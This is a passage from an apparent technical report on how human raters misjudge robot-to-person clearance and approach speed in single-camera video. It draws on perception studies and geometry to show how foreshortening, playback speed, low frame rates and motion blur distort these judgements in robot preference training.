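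Participants judged that the robot, which was 0.60 m wide, would fit through a 0.56 m gap 62.5% of the time. They judged that it wouldn't fit through a 0.65 m gap only 4.7% of the time, so they made the dangerous error far more often than the safe one. The gaps lay across the view, so they were not foreshortened. The researchers suspect that the low camera, 1 m above the floor, made distances look longer, so the result may not hold for other cameras. The participants also wore a headset and steered the robot, so they may have judged gaps differently from a rater watching a clip on a screen.

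Weidensager and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the distance to an object up to 3.7 m away. Their answers averaged 99.3% of the true distance, but the standard deviation was 22.2%, or about 0.8 m at 3.7 m. The average was accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, which doesn't happen when one rater judges one clip.

Weller, Takahashi and colleagues (2018), in *The Object Orientation Effect in Exocentric Distances*, tested how well people judge the gap between two others. Participants looked for three seconds at two virtual people standing 1 to 3.5 m apart, then adjusted a bar to match the gap. They overestimated small gaps and underestimated wide ones, and were most accurate at 2.5 m. The researchers attribute this to a common tendency to pull answers towards the middle of the range tested. If raters do the same with a batch of clips in which most passes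 are wide, they will tend to overestimate the few narrow ones. Participants saw the scene in three dimensions through a headset, so they had more information about depth than a rater gets from flat video.

Participants also judged the virtual people to be closer together when they faced each other than when they faced away. Weller and colleagues had kept the distance between the figures' midpoints equal. They noticed afterwards that the figures' noses protruded, which made the shortest distance between the bodies about 10 cm less when the figures faced each other. Part of the effect could therefore have arisen because participants judged the gap between the bodies, while the researchers measured the distance between midpoints.

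All of these gaps lay across the view or nearly so. The largest of these experiments on depth is Kubota and Fukiage's, which used 654 photographs of rooms with eight points marked in each. Participants estimated the distance in metres from the camera to each point, four points at a time, and the analysis covered 742 people's answers. Kubota and Fukiage repeatedly split the answers to each photograph into two random halves and averaged each half.

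Even these averages, of about nine people each, had a typical error of 1.26 m. The correlation with the true distances was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. A single rater would presumably do worse. The averages also followed a pattern, which the researchers summarise in a curve:

judged distance = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.808

The curve maps 4 m to 4.2 m and 5 m to 4.9 m, so the metre between them shrinks to about 0.65 m. At distances under about 1.7 m, it stretches depth instead. The curve is only a rough summary, since it accounts for less than half of the variation in the answers.

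Much of the remaining error consisted of stretching, shifting or tilting whole scenes, by different amounts in different photographs. When Kubota and Fukiage corrected for this separately in each photograph, the typical error fell to 0.19 m. That figure understates the error because they fitted four adjustable numbers to only eight points, but it suggests that people understand the layout of a room much better than its dimensions. A rater cannot make this correction, and even 0.19 m is almost twice the clearance in the example.

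People also tend to make the same errors, so adding raters would not remove them. After allowing for the true distances, the answers from the two halves of the raters correlated at 0.81, and those from individual raters correlated at 0.51.

People misjudge some distances even when they see the scene in person. In the review *From pictures to reality*, Vishwanath (2023) reports that people can walk blindfolded with good accuracy to an object they have just seen up to 25 m away. But at distances from 2 to 15 m, they underestimate the distance between two objects when they match it to an adjustable gap across their view. Norman, Todd and colleagues cite considerable evidence, from computer displays and real objects, that people perceive intervals in depth differently from intervals across the view.

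It is hard to say which way raters will err overall. They would be too strict if they underestimated gaps in depth, but too lenient if they overestimated small gaps, as the robot drivers and the people judging virtual figures did. There is less doubt that their estimates will be off by tens of centimetres, which means they cannot reliably tell a clearance of 0.10 m from one of 0.40 m.

### Films and sport

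A possible objection is that people rarely get confused about where things are when they watch films and sport on flat screens. Some experiments support this. In *Pictorial depth cues (1995)*, viewers judged the slant of a flat surface to within 3 degrees using only cues that a picture can contain. Vishwanath cites several other studies in which people reliably judged three-dimensional shape from single pictures.

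Slant is easier to judge than clearance, however. It is an angle, so it stays the same if the whole scene is twice as large and twice as far away. The surface is also continuous, and its texture and outline provide information all the way across, whereas the gap between a gripper and a shoulder has no surface to provide such information.

Film audiences mostly need to know who is where and who is in front of whom, and one camera shows that well. If a viewer thinks two actors are 1.5 m apart when they are 1 m apart, the story still makes sense and the viewer never discovers the mistake. Film-makers exploit such mistakes when they stage fights. An actor can throw a punch that misses by a wide margin, and it appears to land because they place the camera so that the gap lies along its line of sight.

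Sports broadcasts help viewers judge distance with several cameras, replays from other angles, and pitch lines of known length. When a decision depends on a few centimetres, as with a ball near the line, professional tennis and football often use systems that calculate the ball's position from several cameras.

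## Why approach speed looks lower than it is

A camera that records only directions also loses the part of any motion that changes an object's distance without changing its direction. How much it loses depends on how much of the robot's velocity is along the line of sight rather than across the view.

### Speed across the view and along it

If the example base drives across the view at 1.5 m/s, 4 m from the camera, its image moves at

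1,000 × 1.5 / 4 = 375 pixels per second

If it drives straight at the camera, its image stays where it is and grows. A base of width W at distance Z is f · W / Z pixels wide. At speed V, that width grows by

f · W · V / Z² = 1,000 × 0.5 × 1.5 / 16 ≈ 47 pixels per second

The base moves equally fast in both cases, but its growth in the image is only an eighth of its sideways motion. This fraction is W / Z, so it falls to a sixteenth if the camera is 8 m away.

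Most robots move at some angle φ to the line of sight. Near the centre of the picture, their sideways image motion is f · V · sin φ / Z. A rater who knows that the base is 4 m away, and judges its speed only from this sideways motion, would get these results:

| Angle between the base's path and the line of sight | Sideways image motion | Speed the rater would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (across the view) | 375 pixels/s | 1.5 m/s |
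| 45° | 265 pixels/s | 1.06 m/s |
| 20° | 128 pixels/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 5° | 33 pixels/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 0° (straight at the camera) | 0 | 0 |

Since sin φ is never more than 1, the inferred speed can't exceed the true speed if the rater has the range right. A rater who thinks the base is 5 m away when it is 4 m away would turn 375 pixels per second into 1.9 m/s.

The limit applies to the robot's own speed, not its approach speed, which falls to zero as the base draws level with the person. The serious underestimates occur when the robot approaches someone along the camera's line of sight, because that viewing angle hides the motion that reduces the clearance.

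### Time to reach the camera

Growth in the image is a weak signal of speed, but it does contain accurate information about time. Dividing the base's width in the image by the rate at which that width grows gives

(f · W / Z) / (f · W · V / Z²) = Z / V

The focal length and the width of the base cancel out, leaving the distance divided by the speed, which is the time until the base reaches the camera if its speed stays the same. Psychologists call this ratio tau. In principle, a driver could use it to decide when to brake for an obstacle without knowing its distance or the car's speed.

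In the example, tau is 125 / 47, or about 2.7 s. For a driver, tau is close to the time until a crash, because the driver's eyes are inside the vehicle that might crash. A rater needs the time until the robot reaches someone else. If a person is standing 0.6 m in front of the base, between it and the camera, the base reaches them in 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 s. In that time, the base's image widens from 125 to 147 pixels. If the base had been driving across the view, its image would have moved 150 pixels, more than its own width.

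Tau can be converted into the time to reach a standing person who is directly in the robot's path:

time to reach the person = tau × (1 − person's distance / robot's distance)

Here the person is 3.4 m from the camera and the robot 4 m, so the ratio of distances is 0.85 and the time is 2.7 × 0.15 = 0.4 s. The result is sensitive to that ratio, so a rater who judges it to be 0.75 gets 0.67 s, and one who judges it to be 0.95 gets 0.13 s.

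If a level camera sees the base's front wheels and the person's feet on a flat floor, the ratio is easy to measure. With the camera 1.5 m up, the wheels appear 375 pixels below the centre of the picture and the feet 441, so the ratio is 375 / 441, or 0.85. Software could do this calculation without knowing the camera's height. The method doesn't work for a gripper in mid-air, and raters presumably don't do this calculation for either kind of robot.

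Tau also ignores acceleration, so a braking robot will arrive later than tau indicates, and one that is speeding up will arrive sooner.

### When two things will meet

An onlooker can also judge by how fast the gap between the two outlines closes. Suppose the base is driving across the view towards a person 0.6 m ahead, with both 4 m from the camera. The apparent gap is 150 pixels and shrinks by 375 pixels per second. Dividing the gap by the rate at which it shrinks gives the correct time to contact, 0.4 s. As with tau, the rater needs neither the range nor the focal length.

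This cue copes well with foreshortening, because an oblique view shrinks the gap and its rate of closure together. If the robot is heading straight for a standing person, the result is

true time × (robot's distance / person's distance)

where both distances are measured from the camera. If the base starts 0.6 m away from the person and comes from behind them at 45 degrees to the line of sight, the estimate is 0.44 s instead of 0.40 s. A rater who looked only at sideways speed would have been wrong by almost a third.

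Some evidence suggests that people can judge timing from a flat screen, despite its lack of a third dimension. Kerzel, Hecht and Kim (1999) cite several studies, including Bootsma and Oudejans (1993), in which observers reliably estimated when objects on flat displays would arrive or pass. A rater who sees a gap close quickly from the side has good reason to be alarmed.

The cue becomes hard to use as the path turns towards the camera. When the path is at 5 degrees to the line of sight, the same 0.6 m gap takes up only about 11 pixels. The cue also gives false alarms when the robot will cross well behind the person.

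An approach can also fail to show up at all in the pixel gap between robot and person. Suppose the robot's base drives towards the camera and passes a person standing 4 m from the camera, again with 0.10 m to spare. If the side of the base nearest the person lies exactly along the camera's axis, that side stays in the centre of the picture at any distance. The edge of the person stays 25 pixels from the centre, so the gap between them stays at 25 pixels as the base approaches.

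| Distance from the camera to the front of the base | Clearance | Apparent gap | Width of the base in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2.00 m | 25 pixels | 83 pixels |
| 5 m | 1.00 m | 25 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 4 m | 0.10 m | 25 pixels | 125 pixels |

The clearance falls by 1.9 m in 1.3 s, but the apparent gap doesn't change. The only sign that the robot is getting closer to the person is that its base widens in the image, and a rater watching the gap may well ignore the widening.

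### Expecting things to move slowly

Geometry limits how much even a perfect observer could learn from the clip. Human observers make additional errors, and one theory predicts that these errors will often make motion in depth look slower than it is.

In *Bayesian motion estimation accounts for a surprising bias in 3D vision*, Welchman, Lam and Bülthoff (2008) report that people sometimes say an object will miss them when it is on a collision course with their head. They attribute this to the brain's expectation that objects move slowly. This expectation makes little difference when the eyes provide a clear signal, but the brain relies on it more when the signal is poor, which makes the object seem slower.

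Signals about motion in depth are usually poorer than signals about sideways motion, so the expectation reduces perceived approach speed more than perceived sideways speed. As an invented example, suppose an object approaches at 1.5 m/s and drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s. If the observer perceives 60% of the approach speed and 90% of the sideways speed, the object seems to approach at 0.9 m/s and drift at 0.18 m/s. Its path then seems to be 11 degrees from head-on instead of 8, so an object that will hit the edge of the head may seem to pass beside it. Welchman and colleagues tested a model of this kind in separate experiments on sensitivity and bias, and report that it accounted for people's answers.

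Later evidence is mixed. In *Sensory uncertainty leads to systematic misperception of the direction of motion* (2015), Fulvio, Rosen and Rokers showed observers in 3D glasses a white dot that moved in a random direction for one second and then vanished. The observers moved a paddle around a circle to where they thought it would have intercepted the dot. For the first experiment, the paper reports 200 trials from each of five observers at each of six levels of contrast.

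When the dot was brightest, the observers were accurate. For dots heading within 64 degrees of straight at them, their answers were off by an average of 4.25 degrees, towards the head-on direction, the opposite of the earlier bias. At the lowest contrast, they often confused approaching dots with receding ones, in up to 30% of trials according to *If it’s not moving it’ll hit you*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the work. Observers rarely confused left with right.

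*Systematic misperceptions of 3-D motion* (2018) partly reconciles these results. In experiments with a virtual-reality headset and a desktop 3D display, observers both showed the sideways bias and confused approach with retreat. The errors depended on the object's contrast, its distance from the observer, and how far it was from the centre of the observer's vision.

These experiments don't measure how wrong a rater will be about a robot. The dots in the 2015 study moved at no more than 6.2 cm/s in depth, a small fraction of the example base's speed. Observers also judged motion relative to themselves, while a rater judges motion relative to someone else in the picture. But the observers saw a different image with each eye, which a rater watching ordinary video does not. Even so, Fulvio and colleagues had to exclude some volunteers, fewer than 10%, who had trouble viewing the display or couldn't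 tell whether the dot was approaching. If poor signals cause the errors, a clip from one camera should make them worse.

The effect of contrast probably carries over more directly, because researchers have also found it for sideways motion on ordinary screens. People tend to see the fainter of two objects as slower when both move at the same speed. A grey robot in a dim corridor may therefore look slower than a white one, even if it moves straight across the view.

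### One runner chasing another

The experiments in *A catch-up illusion arising from a distance-dependent perception bias* are closer to a rater's task, because participants watched two other parties. One animated runner chased another while a simulated camera moved in front of or behind them. Participants compared the chaser's speed with the leading runner's, and in all five experiments with motion in depth their judgments differed significantly from the truth.

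When the runners were getting closer to the camera, the chaser looked slower than it was, and had to run faster than the other runner for the two to seem equally fast. When the runners were getting further away, the chaser looked faster than it was and seemed to be catching up when it was not.

Approach speed would look lower than it is if people perceived distances as compressed, so that a metre far from the camera seemed shorter than a metre near it. Whoever is further from the camera would then seem to cover less ground. The study compared several such explanations, and a medium amount of compression fitted viewers' answers in most conditions.

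Kubota and Fukiage's curve for distances judged from photographs gives a rough estimate of the effect. Its slope is 0.68 at 4 m, so a viewer who judged speed from these distances would see a base approaching the camera at 1.5 m/s as moving at about 1.0 m/s. At 8 m the slope is 0.50 and the apparent speed is 0.75 m/s. This estimate extrapolates from photographs to video, where the base's growing image gives viewers extra information, so the real error may be smaller.

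The same curve can be applied to a robot following a person. If the person is walking towards the camera at 1.4 m/s and is 4 m from it, a robot a metre behind them would have to travel at about 1.55 m/s to seem to be keeping pace. A rater could watch it gain 0.15 m on the person every second and think the gap was constant. If both were moving away from the camera, the error would reverse, and a robot keeping its distance might look as if it were closing in.

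### Large and small robots

Size also affects perceived speed. *The “Spinner” Illusion* quotes a classic finding that larger figures look slower, other things being equal. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* reviews the same effect, in which observers underestimate the speed of large objects such as trains and aircraft.

One possible reason is that people judge speed partly relative to an object's size. At 1.5 m/s, the 0.5 m base covers three times its own width each second, while a 1 m base covers only one and a half times its width. Another possible reason is where people look. In one study covered by the review, observers looked further from the front of large objects than of small ones. A follow-up study placed small dots on the fronts of both to draw observers' gaze, and the illusion disappeared. A bright marker on the front of a large robot might therefore help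 raters judge its speed, although a result with simple objects may not carry over to a machine with moving arms.

When objects approach the observer, size has the opposite effect. People expect a large object to arrive sooner than a small one (the size-arrival effect), which suggests they see the large one as faster. A teaching page from Hanover College links this effect to accidents in which a car turns across the path of a motorcycle because the driver thinks the motorcycle is further away than it is.

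For robots, this suggests that raters will tend to underestimate the speed of a large machine crossing the picture and overestimate how long a small one will take to reach the camera. The second error seems more worrying in homes, where robots are likely to be small. But the size-arrival effect concerns objects approaching the observer, so it may affect raters less when they are judging a robot's approach to someone else in the picture.

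### Playback speed

All of this assumes the clip plays at its true speed. Robotics laboratories often speed up their demonstration videos, especially those of arms doing slow household tasks, and usually show the speed-up factor in a corner of the frame. Editors also slow clips down to make brief events easier to see.

If a clip plays at k times its true speed, every speed in it is multiplied by k and every duration is divided by k. Accelerations are multiplied by k², because they are changes of speed per second and both parts of that change. Distances stay the same. For the example base, braking from 1.5 m/s to a halt in 0.3 s, the results are:

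| Quantity | Half speed | True speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the base | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Lowest time to collision in the pass | 0.27 s | 0.13 s | 0.07 s |
| Braking | 1.25 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| Minimum clearance | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |

Slow motion is the greater danger if the rater doesn't know about it. A robot that passes just over a metre from someone at 3 m/s has a lowest time to collision of 0.67 s, which is below the 0.7 s cut-off from Jafari and colleagues' comfort study. When the video plays at half speed, the rater sees 1.33 s, well above the cut-off. The person seems to have twice as long to step aside. Braking also looks four times gentler, so the robot seems smooth and unhurried.

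A sped-up clip makes the robot look more dangerous than it was, which is an error on the safe side. But a rater who has watched many sped-up clips may assume that an unlabelled clip of a fast robot is also sped up, and approve a pass that really was that fast. When a rater compares two clips, a difference in playback speed could decide which one they prefer, and the reward model would be trained as if the robot's behaviour had decided it.

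Raters can sometimes detect a false playback speed from other things in the scene. A cup that falls 1 m takes 0.45 s to reach the floor, but only 0.23 s in video played at double speed. People walking at double speed look comical. But the person in the example is standing still, and a wheeled robot has no natural pace that a viewer would recognise.

### A misjudged speed in preference training

A case from robot training shows how a small difference in direction can mislead someone judging speed. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write six rules for computing the reward, and trained a simulated robot with each one. A volunteer watched videos of the six results and picked the best and the worst, and the language model used these choices to write six new rules. This continued for five rounds.

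In one task, the goal was to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. The six robots in the first round had true scores of 0.593, 2.744, 4.520, 0.192, 2.517 and 5.937, which the volunteer could not see. The volunteer eliminated the two lowest-scoring robots, which were mostly spinning, and compared the others by how quickly they left the picture. The volunteer correctly judged two of these to be slower. But the remaining two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.520 over the one that scored 5.937.

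Timing a robot's exit from the picture is a reasonable method if every robot runs straight across the view, but a robot's heading changes how far it must travel to leave. Suppose the camera from the example takes pictures 1,280 pixels wide and a robot starts in the centre, 4 m away. If it heads 20 degrees towards the camera from straight across, it leaves the picture after 2.2 m. If it heads 20 degrees away, it leaves after 3.6 m, because the view widens with distance. At those angles, a robot running towards the camera at 1.0 m/s would leave before one running away at 1.5 m/s. Even with headings 5 degrees either side of straight across, the distances differ by 12%.

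The error had little lasting effect. In the next four rounds, the volunteer chose robots that scored 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983, although in the fourth round the volunteer again missed the best robot, which scored 6.813. Yu and colleagues report that volunteers' choices mostly agreed with those based on the true scores, and that people could reliably filter out very poor results. This is reassuring when a robot only has to improve on average, but less so for near-collisions, where a single wrong approval may matter. The researchers could identify the mistake only because the simulator had recorded the true scores.

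A patterned floor gives raters a better cue to speed. *AlignDiff* (2023) asked raters to rank three five-second videos of a simulated humanoid by speed, and told them that faster movement of the floor grid generally meant a faster robot. They could answer "None" if they found a video hard to judge.

Counting the floor tiles a robot crosses is a better way to judge its speed than watching how fast it moves across the screen, because the tiles are the same size on the floor wherever they appear in the picture. If the tiles are 0.3 m wide, a base that crosses five a second along a row is moving at 1.5 m/s, whether it is crossing the view or driving straight at the camera. The method needs a floor with a visible pattern of known size, and it measures only the speed of the base, not the speed of a gripper on an arm that swings out towards someone.

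## What frame rate and motion blur remove

A robot may come closest to a person between two frames, so even a rater who knew the distance to everything in every frame could misjudge how close it came. Frames are 0.2 s apart at 5 frames a second and 0.033 s apart at 30.

### What falls between frames

Suppose a robot drives past a person in a straight line at speed v, with a minimum clearance of b, and the frame interval is T. Some frame always falls within T/2 of the closest moment, and in that time the robot travels at most vT/2. At the closest moment the robot is moving at right angles to the gap, so by Pythagoras' theorem the nearest frame can show a clearance of at most

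√(b² + (vT/2)²)

At 5 frames a second, the example base travels up to 0.15 m in half a frame interval, so the frame nearest the closest approach may show a distance of 0.18 m instead of the true 0.10 m. At 30 frames a second, that frame shows at most 0.103 m.

These are worst cases, in which the closest moment falls exactly halfway between two frames. If the timing is random, the nearest frame at 5 frames a second shows 0.13 m on average. The robot's shape can reduce the loss further. A straight side 0.5 m long on the base takes a third of a second to pass the person, so at least one frame will show the true clearance even at 5 frames a second. A gripper or a protruding tool passes too quickly to guarantee such a frame.

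An arm may also reach towards someone, stop short and pull back. If its acceleration away from the person is a constant a throughout the turn, its clearance t seconds before or after the closest moment is ½at² above the minimum. Setting t to T/2 gives a maximum loss of

aT²/8

If a robot's closest point to a person falls between frames, video at 5 frames a second can overstate the closest distance by 5 cm when the robot accelerates at 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of a falling object. A gripper that stopped 5 cm from someone's face could appear to have stopped 10 cm away.

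| Frames per second | Travel between frames at 1.5 m/s | Most the nearest frame can show in the example (true value 0.10 m) | Most it can miss when an arm reverses at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 0.76 m | possibly the whole reach |
| 5 | 0.30 m | 0.18 m | 50 mm |
| 10 | 0.15 m | 0.125 m | 12.5 mm |
| 15 | 0.10 m | 0.112 m | 5.6 mm |
| 30 | 0.05 m | 0.103 m | 1.4 mm |
| 60 | 0.025 m | 0.101 m | 0.3 mm |

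Missing frames can only overstate the minimum clearance, making the robot look safer than it was, because the smallest clearance in the recorded frames can't be lower than the smallest in the whole encounter. At 5 frames a second, a gripper that brushes a sleeve at 1.5 m/s may be 0.15 m away in the nearest frame, so the video can miss the contact entirely. A rater's estimate of the minimum clearance can still be too low if the rater underestimates the distances in the recorded frames.

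A low frame rate can also make the approach look slower than it was. Dividing the change in clearance between two frames by the time between them gives an average speed, which can't exceed the highest approach speed in that interval. In the worst case at 5 frames a second, the frames on either side of the closest moment both show a clearance of 0.18 m, so the calculated speed is zero even though the gap narrowed and widened between them.

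A developer can calculate an upper limit on how far the clearance could have dipped below its smallest recorded value between frames. The limit is half the frame interval times the fastest speed at which the gap could close. If the robot moves at up to 1.5 m/s and the person at up to 1.6 m/s, the limit is 0.31 m at 5 frames a second and 0.05 m at 30. It holds for any path, including sudden turns.

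### Frame rates in robot datasets

*DROID* (2024) describes a large collection of robot-arm recordings, all made at 15 frames a second with three stereo cameras. According to the table, that frame rate is high enough to record most close passes with an error of no more than about a centimetre.

However, developers often discard frames after recording. *Being-H0.5* (2026) combines many robot datasets into about 14,000 hours of recordings with some 1.5 billion frames, or about 30 frames a second. Its developers removed duplicates and kept 30% of the frames. If they thinned the recordings evenly, about 9 frames a second remain, and the gap in the example pass could appear as large as 0.13 m.

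Some filters remove particular moments instead. *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a version of DROID that keeps only stretches of at least a second in which the robot was active. This suits teaching a robot to move, but a person can come closest by leaning towards a robot that has stopped. The filter would remove that moment, so clips cut from the data would not show it to raters.

An evaluator may also receive fewer frames per second than the camera recorded. The automatic evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested mostly received one frame a second.

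### Motion blur

Motion blur removes information within a frame. The length of the smear is

blur length = speed × exposure

At 30 frames a second, the exposure can last at most 1/30 s. In that time the example base moves 5 cm. If it is crossing the view 4 m from the camera, the smear is 12.5 pixels long, half the width of a 25-pixel gap.

The direction of the smear determines whether it hides any of the gap. When a robot passes someone in a straight line, the smear at the closest moment runs alongside the gap and doesn't cover it. When an arm reaches straight towards someone across the view, the smear can cover part of the gap. The gripper's image has a solid part, which ends where the gripper was when the exposure began, and a faint part, which ends where it was when the exposure finished. If the gripper moved from 0.10 m away to 0.05 m away during the exposure, a rater who measures from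 the solid part will get 0.10 m, twice the gap at the end of the exposure.

Blur does less harm when an arm stops short and reverses, because the arm is slow around the turning point. With an acceleration of 10 m/s² and an exposure of 1/30 s centred on the turn, the gripper moves only 1.4 mm toward the person and 1.4 mm back. The frame nearest the turn may therefore be quite sharp, although the arm was blurred just before it.

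A moving camera smears the person as well as the robot. If the smear runs in the direction of the gap between them and is longer than the gap, no part of the gap stays clear for the whole exposure. A camera turning sideways at 45 degrees a second produces a smear of about 26 pixels in 1/30 s, which is longer than the 25-pixel gap. A camera on the robot can easily turn that fast.

Motion blur can make thin tools almost invisible. Suppose an arm moves a screwdriver sideways at 1.5 m/s, and its 1 cm wide shaft travels 5 cm during the exposure. The shaft covers each point for at most a fifth of the exposure, so it appears with about a fifth of its normal contrast. A rater who sees the gripper but misses a 15 cm tool pointing at the person will overestimate the clearance by 15 cm.

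Blur is worse in dim rooms because the camera needs a longer exposure to collect enough light. If a room has a quarter of the light, an exposure of 1/120 s has to become 1/30 s, and the smear from the example base grows from 1.25 cm to 5 cm. The camera could instead open its lens wider or amplify the signal, but a wider opening reduces the range of distances in focus, and amplification makes the picture grainier. At 15 frames a second, the exposure can be as long as 1/15 s, which produces a smear of 10 cm. Some cameras also reduce their frame rate in poor light to allow longer exposures, so a clip from a living room in the evening may have fewer frames and more blur than one from a laboratory.

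A smear gives some evidence of speed, because its length divided by the exposure time is the object's speed across the picture. A rater is unlikely to know the exposure time, but may still recognise a long streak as a sign of fast movement.

### Uneven timing, rolling shutter and compression

Frames don't always arrive at equal intervals. In *Speed Analysis From Video*, Beauchamp, Pentecost and colleagues built a timing light to measure the intervals in three cameras. One kept a constant frame rate, one varied slightly and one varied more. The researchers wanted to calculate vehicle speed by dividing the distance moved by the time between frames, so an error in the time produces an error in the speed.

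In the example, if a camera recording at 30 frames a second skips one frame, the base will move 10 cm between two recorded frames. Software that assumes the normal frame interval would calculate a speed of 3 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. If the missing frame was the one nearest the moment of closest approach, the smallest recorded clearance could be 0.112 m, the same as at 15 frames a second.

Streaming software sometimes drops frames to save bandwidth. *Investigation of minimum frame rate for low-latency planetary surface teleoperations* (2017) describes a system that dropped frames when the picture contained little motion and reduced resolution when it contained a lot. Such a system might detect little motion when a gripper darts towards someone in an otherwise still room, and could then drop the frames most needed to judge how close and how fast it came.

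Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of the picture one after another. If this takes 20 ms from top to bottom, the example base moves 3 cm across the view in that time, and its upright edges appear to lean by up to 7.5 pixels. The distortion hardly affects the gap between a gripper and a shoulder at the same height in the picture, because the camera records both at almost the same moment.

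### What low frame rates do to people's judgements

In *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, Chen and Thropp (2007) examined more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames a second for many tasks, though performance was acceptable at around 10. Viewers found quality and watchability acceptable at rates as low as 5, although they generally preferred 15 or more. A rater may therefore find a clip watchable even when its frame rate makes the task harder.

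People can perform much worse at very low frame rates. *Investigation of minimum frame rate* cites a study of a shooting game in which players did up to seven times worse at 4 frames a second than at 30. In another study it cites, operators of undersea equipment performed considerably worse and less consistently below 5 frames a second, although they could manage with low resolution and little colour.

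The right frame rate depends on the task. Kim and Kirollos (2026), in *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft*, note that performance in the studies Chen and Thropp reviewed usually stopped improving before the rate reached 35 frames a second, and in some cases at 5. In one of those studies, people judging how much a bar had grown were most accurate at 10 to 40 frames a second and least accurate at 160.

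Ellis, Fürstenau and Mittendorf ran the experiment most like judging whether a robot will brake in time. In *Determination of Frame Rate Requirements for Video-panorama-based Virtual Towers using Visual Discrimination*, they asked 13 air traffic controllers to watch simulated landings and say as soon as possible whether each aircraft would stop before the end of the runway. One group saw 6 frames a second, another 12 and the third 24. The groups with higher frame rates were better at distinguishing aircraft that would stop from those that wouldn't.

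Controllers in the two groups with lower frame rates said the aircraft seemed to move "too fast" and that this made the task difficult. They were also more likely to predict an overrun when an aircraft was going to stop. Raters who made the same mistake about robots would reject some that braked properly. All 13 controllers leaned towards predicting an overrun, partly because about two thirds of the aircraft did overrun, but the tendency was stronger at lower frame rates.

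Ellis and colleagues estimate that performance would stop improving between 30 and 80 frames a second. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment saw more than 24. Each group also had only four or five people.

van Erp and Padmos (2003), in *Image Parameters for Driving With Indirect Viewing Systems*, found a different pattern among eight military driving instructors in a simulator. The picture updated 3, 5 or 10 times a second, with a comparison condition at 30. The update rate had no significant effect on how well the instructors estimated speed or distance, but at lower rates they started braking later. As update rate or resolution fell, the time to collision when they began to brake dropped from 3.0 s to 2.4 s. The lowest time to collision during braking also dropped, from 2.3 s to 1.9 s, though the evidence that update rate contributed to this was weak. Collisions were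 rare and no more common in the poorer conditions.

So a low frame rate made the controllers more cautious and the drivers less cautious. Viewpoint may explain the difference. The drivers saw the whole scene move towards them as they drove, while the controllers watched another vehicle from outside, as a rater does. The controllers are therefore the better guide to whether a robot will look too fast, but neither experiment tested judgements of a small gap between a machine and a person.

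Fast movement can make an object easier or harder to detect, depending on the frame rate. In tests with artificial video, *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery* (Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues, 2006) found that viewers had more difficulty detecting faster targets than slower ones at 1 frame a second, but less at 30. Movement attracts attention if there are enough frames to show it, but with too few, a fast robot seems to jump from one place to another.

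Viewers may fill in the motion between frames. Kim and Kirollos cite a study in which people watching fast objects at 60 frames a second learned to predict or fill in the missing motion. A smooth path between frames is a good guess for a base driving straight past someone, but it could be badly wrong for an arm that darts out and back, because the gripper may appear in the same place in the frames before and after, as if it had never moved.

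Low frame rates may also leave people with less attention for other things. In *Stroboscopic Vision When Interacting With Multiple Moving Objects*, participants tracked several objects while their view was interrupted, and responded to occasional sounds. Fewer glimpses per second made their tracking worse in two of the three viewing conditions. At the lowest rate, they responded to the sounds more slowly in all three. A rater following a robot and several people might have the same difficulty.

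The screen may also affect how fast a robot looks. Zivony and Lamy (2015) report an earlier finding that motion looked about 16% faster when each image appeared for 50 ms, followed by a 50 ms blank, than when it stayed on for the full 100 ms.

Some evidence favours more frames over more detail, if developers have to choose between them. Moharrer, Tang and Luo (2020), in *With Motion Perception, Good Visual Acuity May Not Be Necessary for Driving*, showed 20 people road videos from a British driving test, reduced from 25 frames a second to 2.5. The participants detected 78% of the hazards, but only 65% when a meaningless picture interrupted the motion between frames. A filter that made their eyesight much less sharp had no significant effect on the detection rate. Both conditions used the same low frame rate, so the comparison doesn't show how many hazards people would have detected at 25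 frames a second. Blurred eyesight is also likely to matter more for judging a 10 cm gap between a robot and a person than for noticing a car pulling out.

### Smooth video is not enough

A clip that looks smooth can still miss the closest moment. *The Turing Test for Telepresence* (2015) estimates that motion looks smooth if an object moves across the viewer's field of vision by no more than about 0.4 degrees per frame. If a picture 1,280 pixels wide fills 30 degrees of the rater's view, the example base crosses it at about 9 degrees a second and should look smooth at 22 frames a second.

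If the camera were 8 m away instead of 4 m, the base would move half as far across the picture, and 11 frames a second would be enough for its motion to look smooth. But the base would still travel the same number of metres between frames, so the nearest frame could show a gap of 0.12 m instead of 0.10 m. *The window of visibility* models when people can tell video from continuous motion, and the frame rate it requires likewise depends on how fast the image moves and how much fine detail it contains. A robot approaching along the camera's line of sight barely moves across the picture, so it can look smooth at a low frame rate even if it is closing quickly on someone.

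### Why more frames are only a partial cure

A higher frame rate helps when the closest moment falls between frames, but it doesn't help measure distance from the camera. At 30 frames a second, the smallest clearance seen in the example can exceed the true minimum by at most 3 mm. Filming at 240 would remove almost all of that error, but 3 mm is far smaller than the 0.18 m average error that Bertoni and colleagues calculated for estimating a person's distance from their height at 4 m. If the gap between the robot and the person lies along the camera's line of sight, it isn't visible at any frame rate.

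Averaging over more frames doesn't help much either, because a rater who misjudges a person's height makes the same error in every frame.

More frames per second can still help a rater use any depth cues in the clip, because they are more likely to include the moment when the robot's wheels are beside the person's feet or the gripper covers part of a sleeve. They also require shorter exposures. At 120 frames a second, the smear from the example base can't exceed 1.25 cm, though the room must be bright enough for the picture to remain clear.

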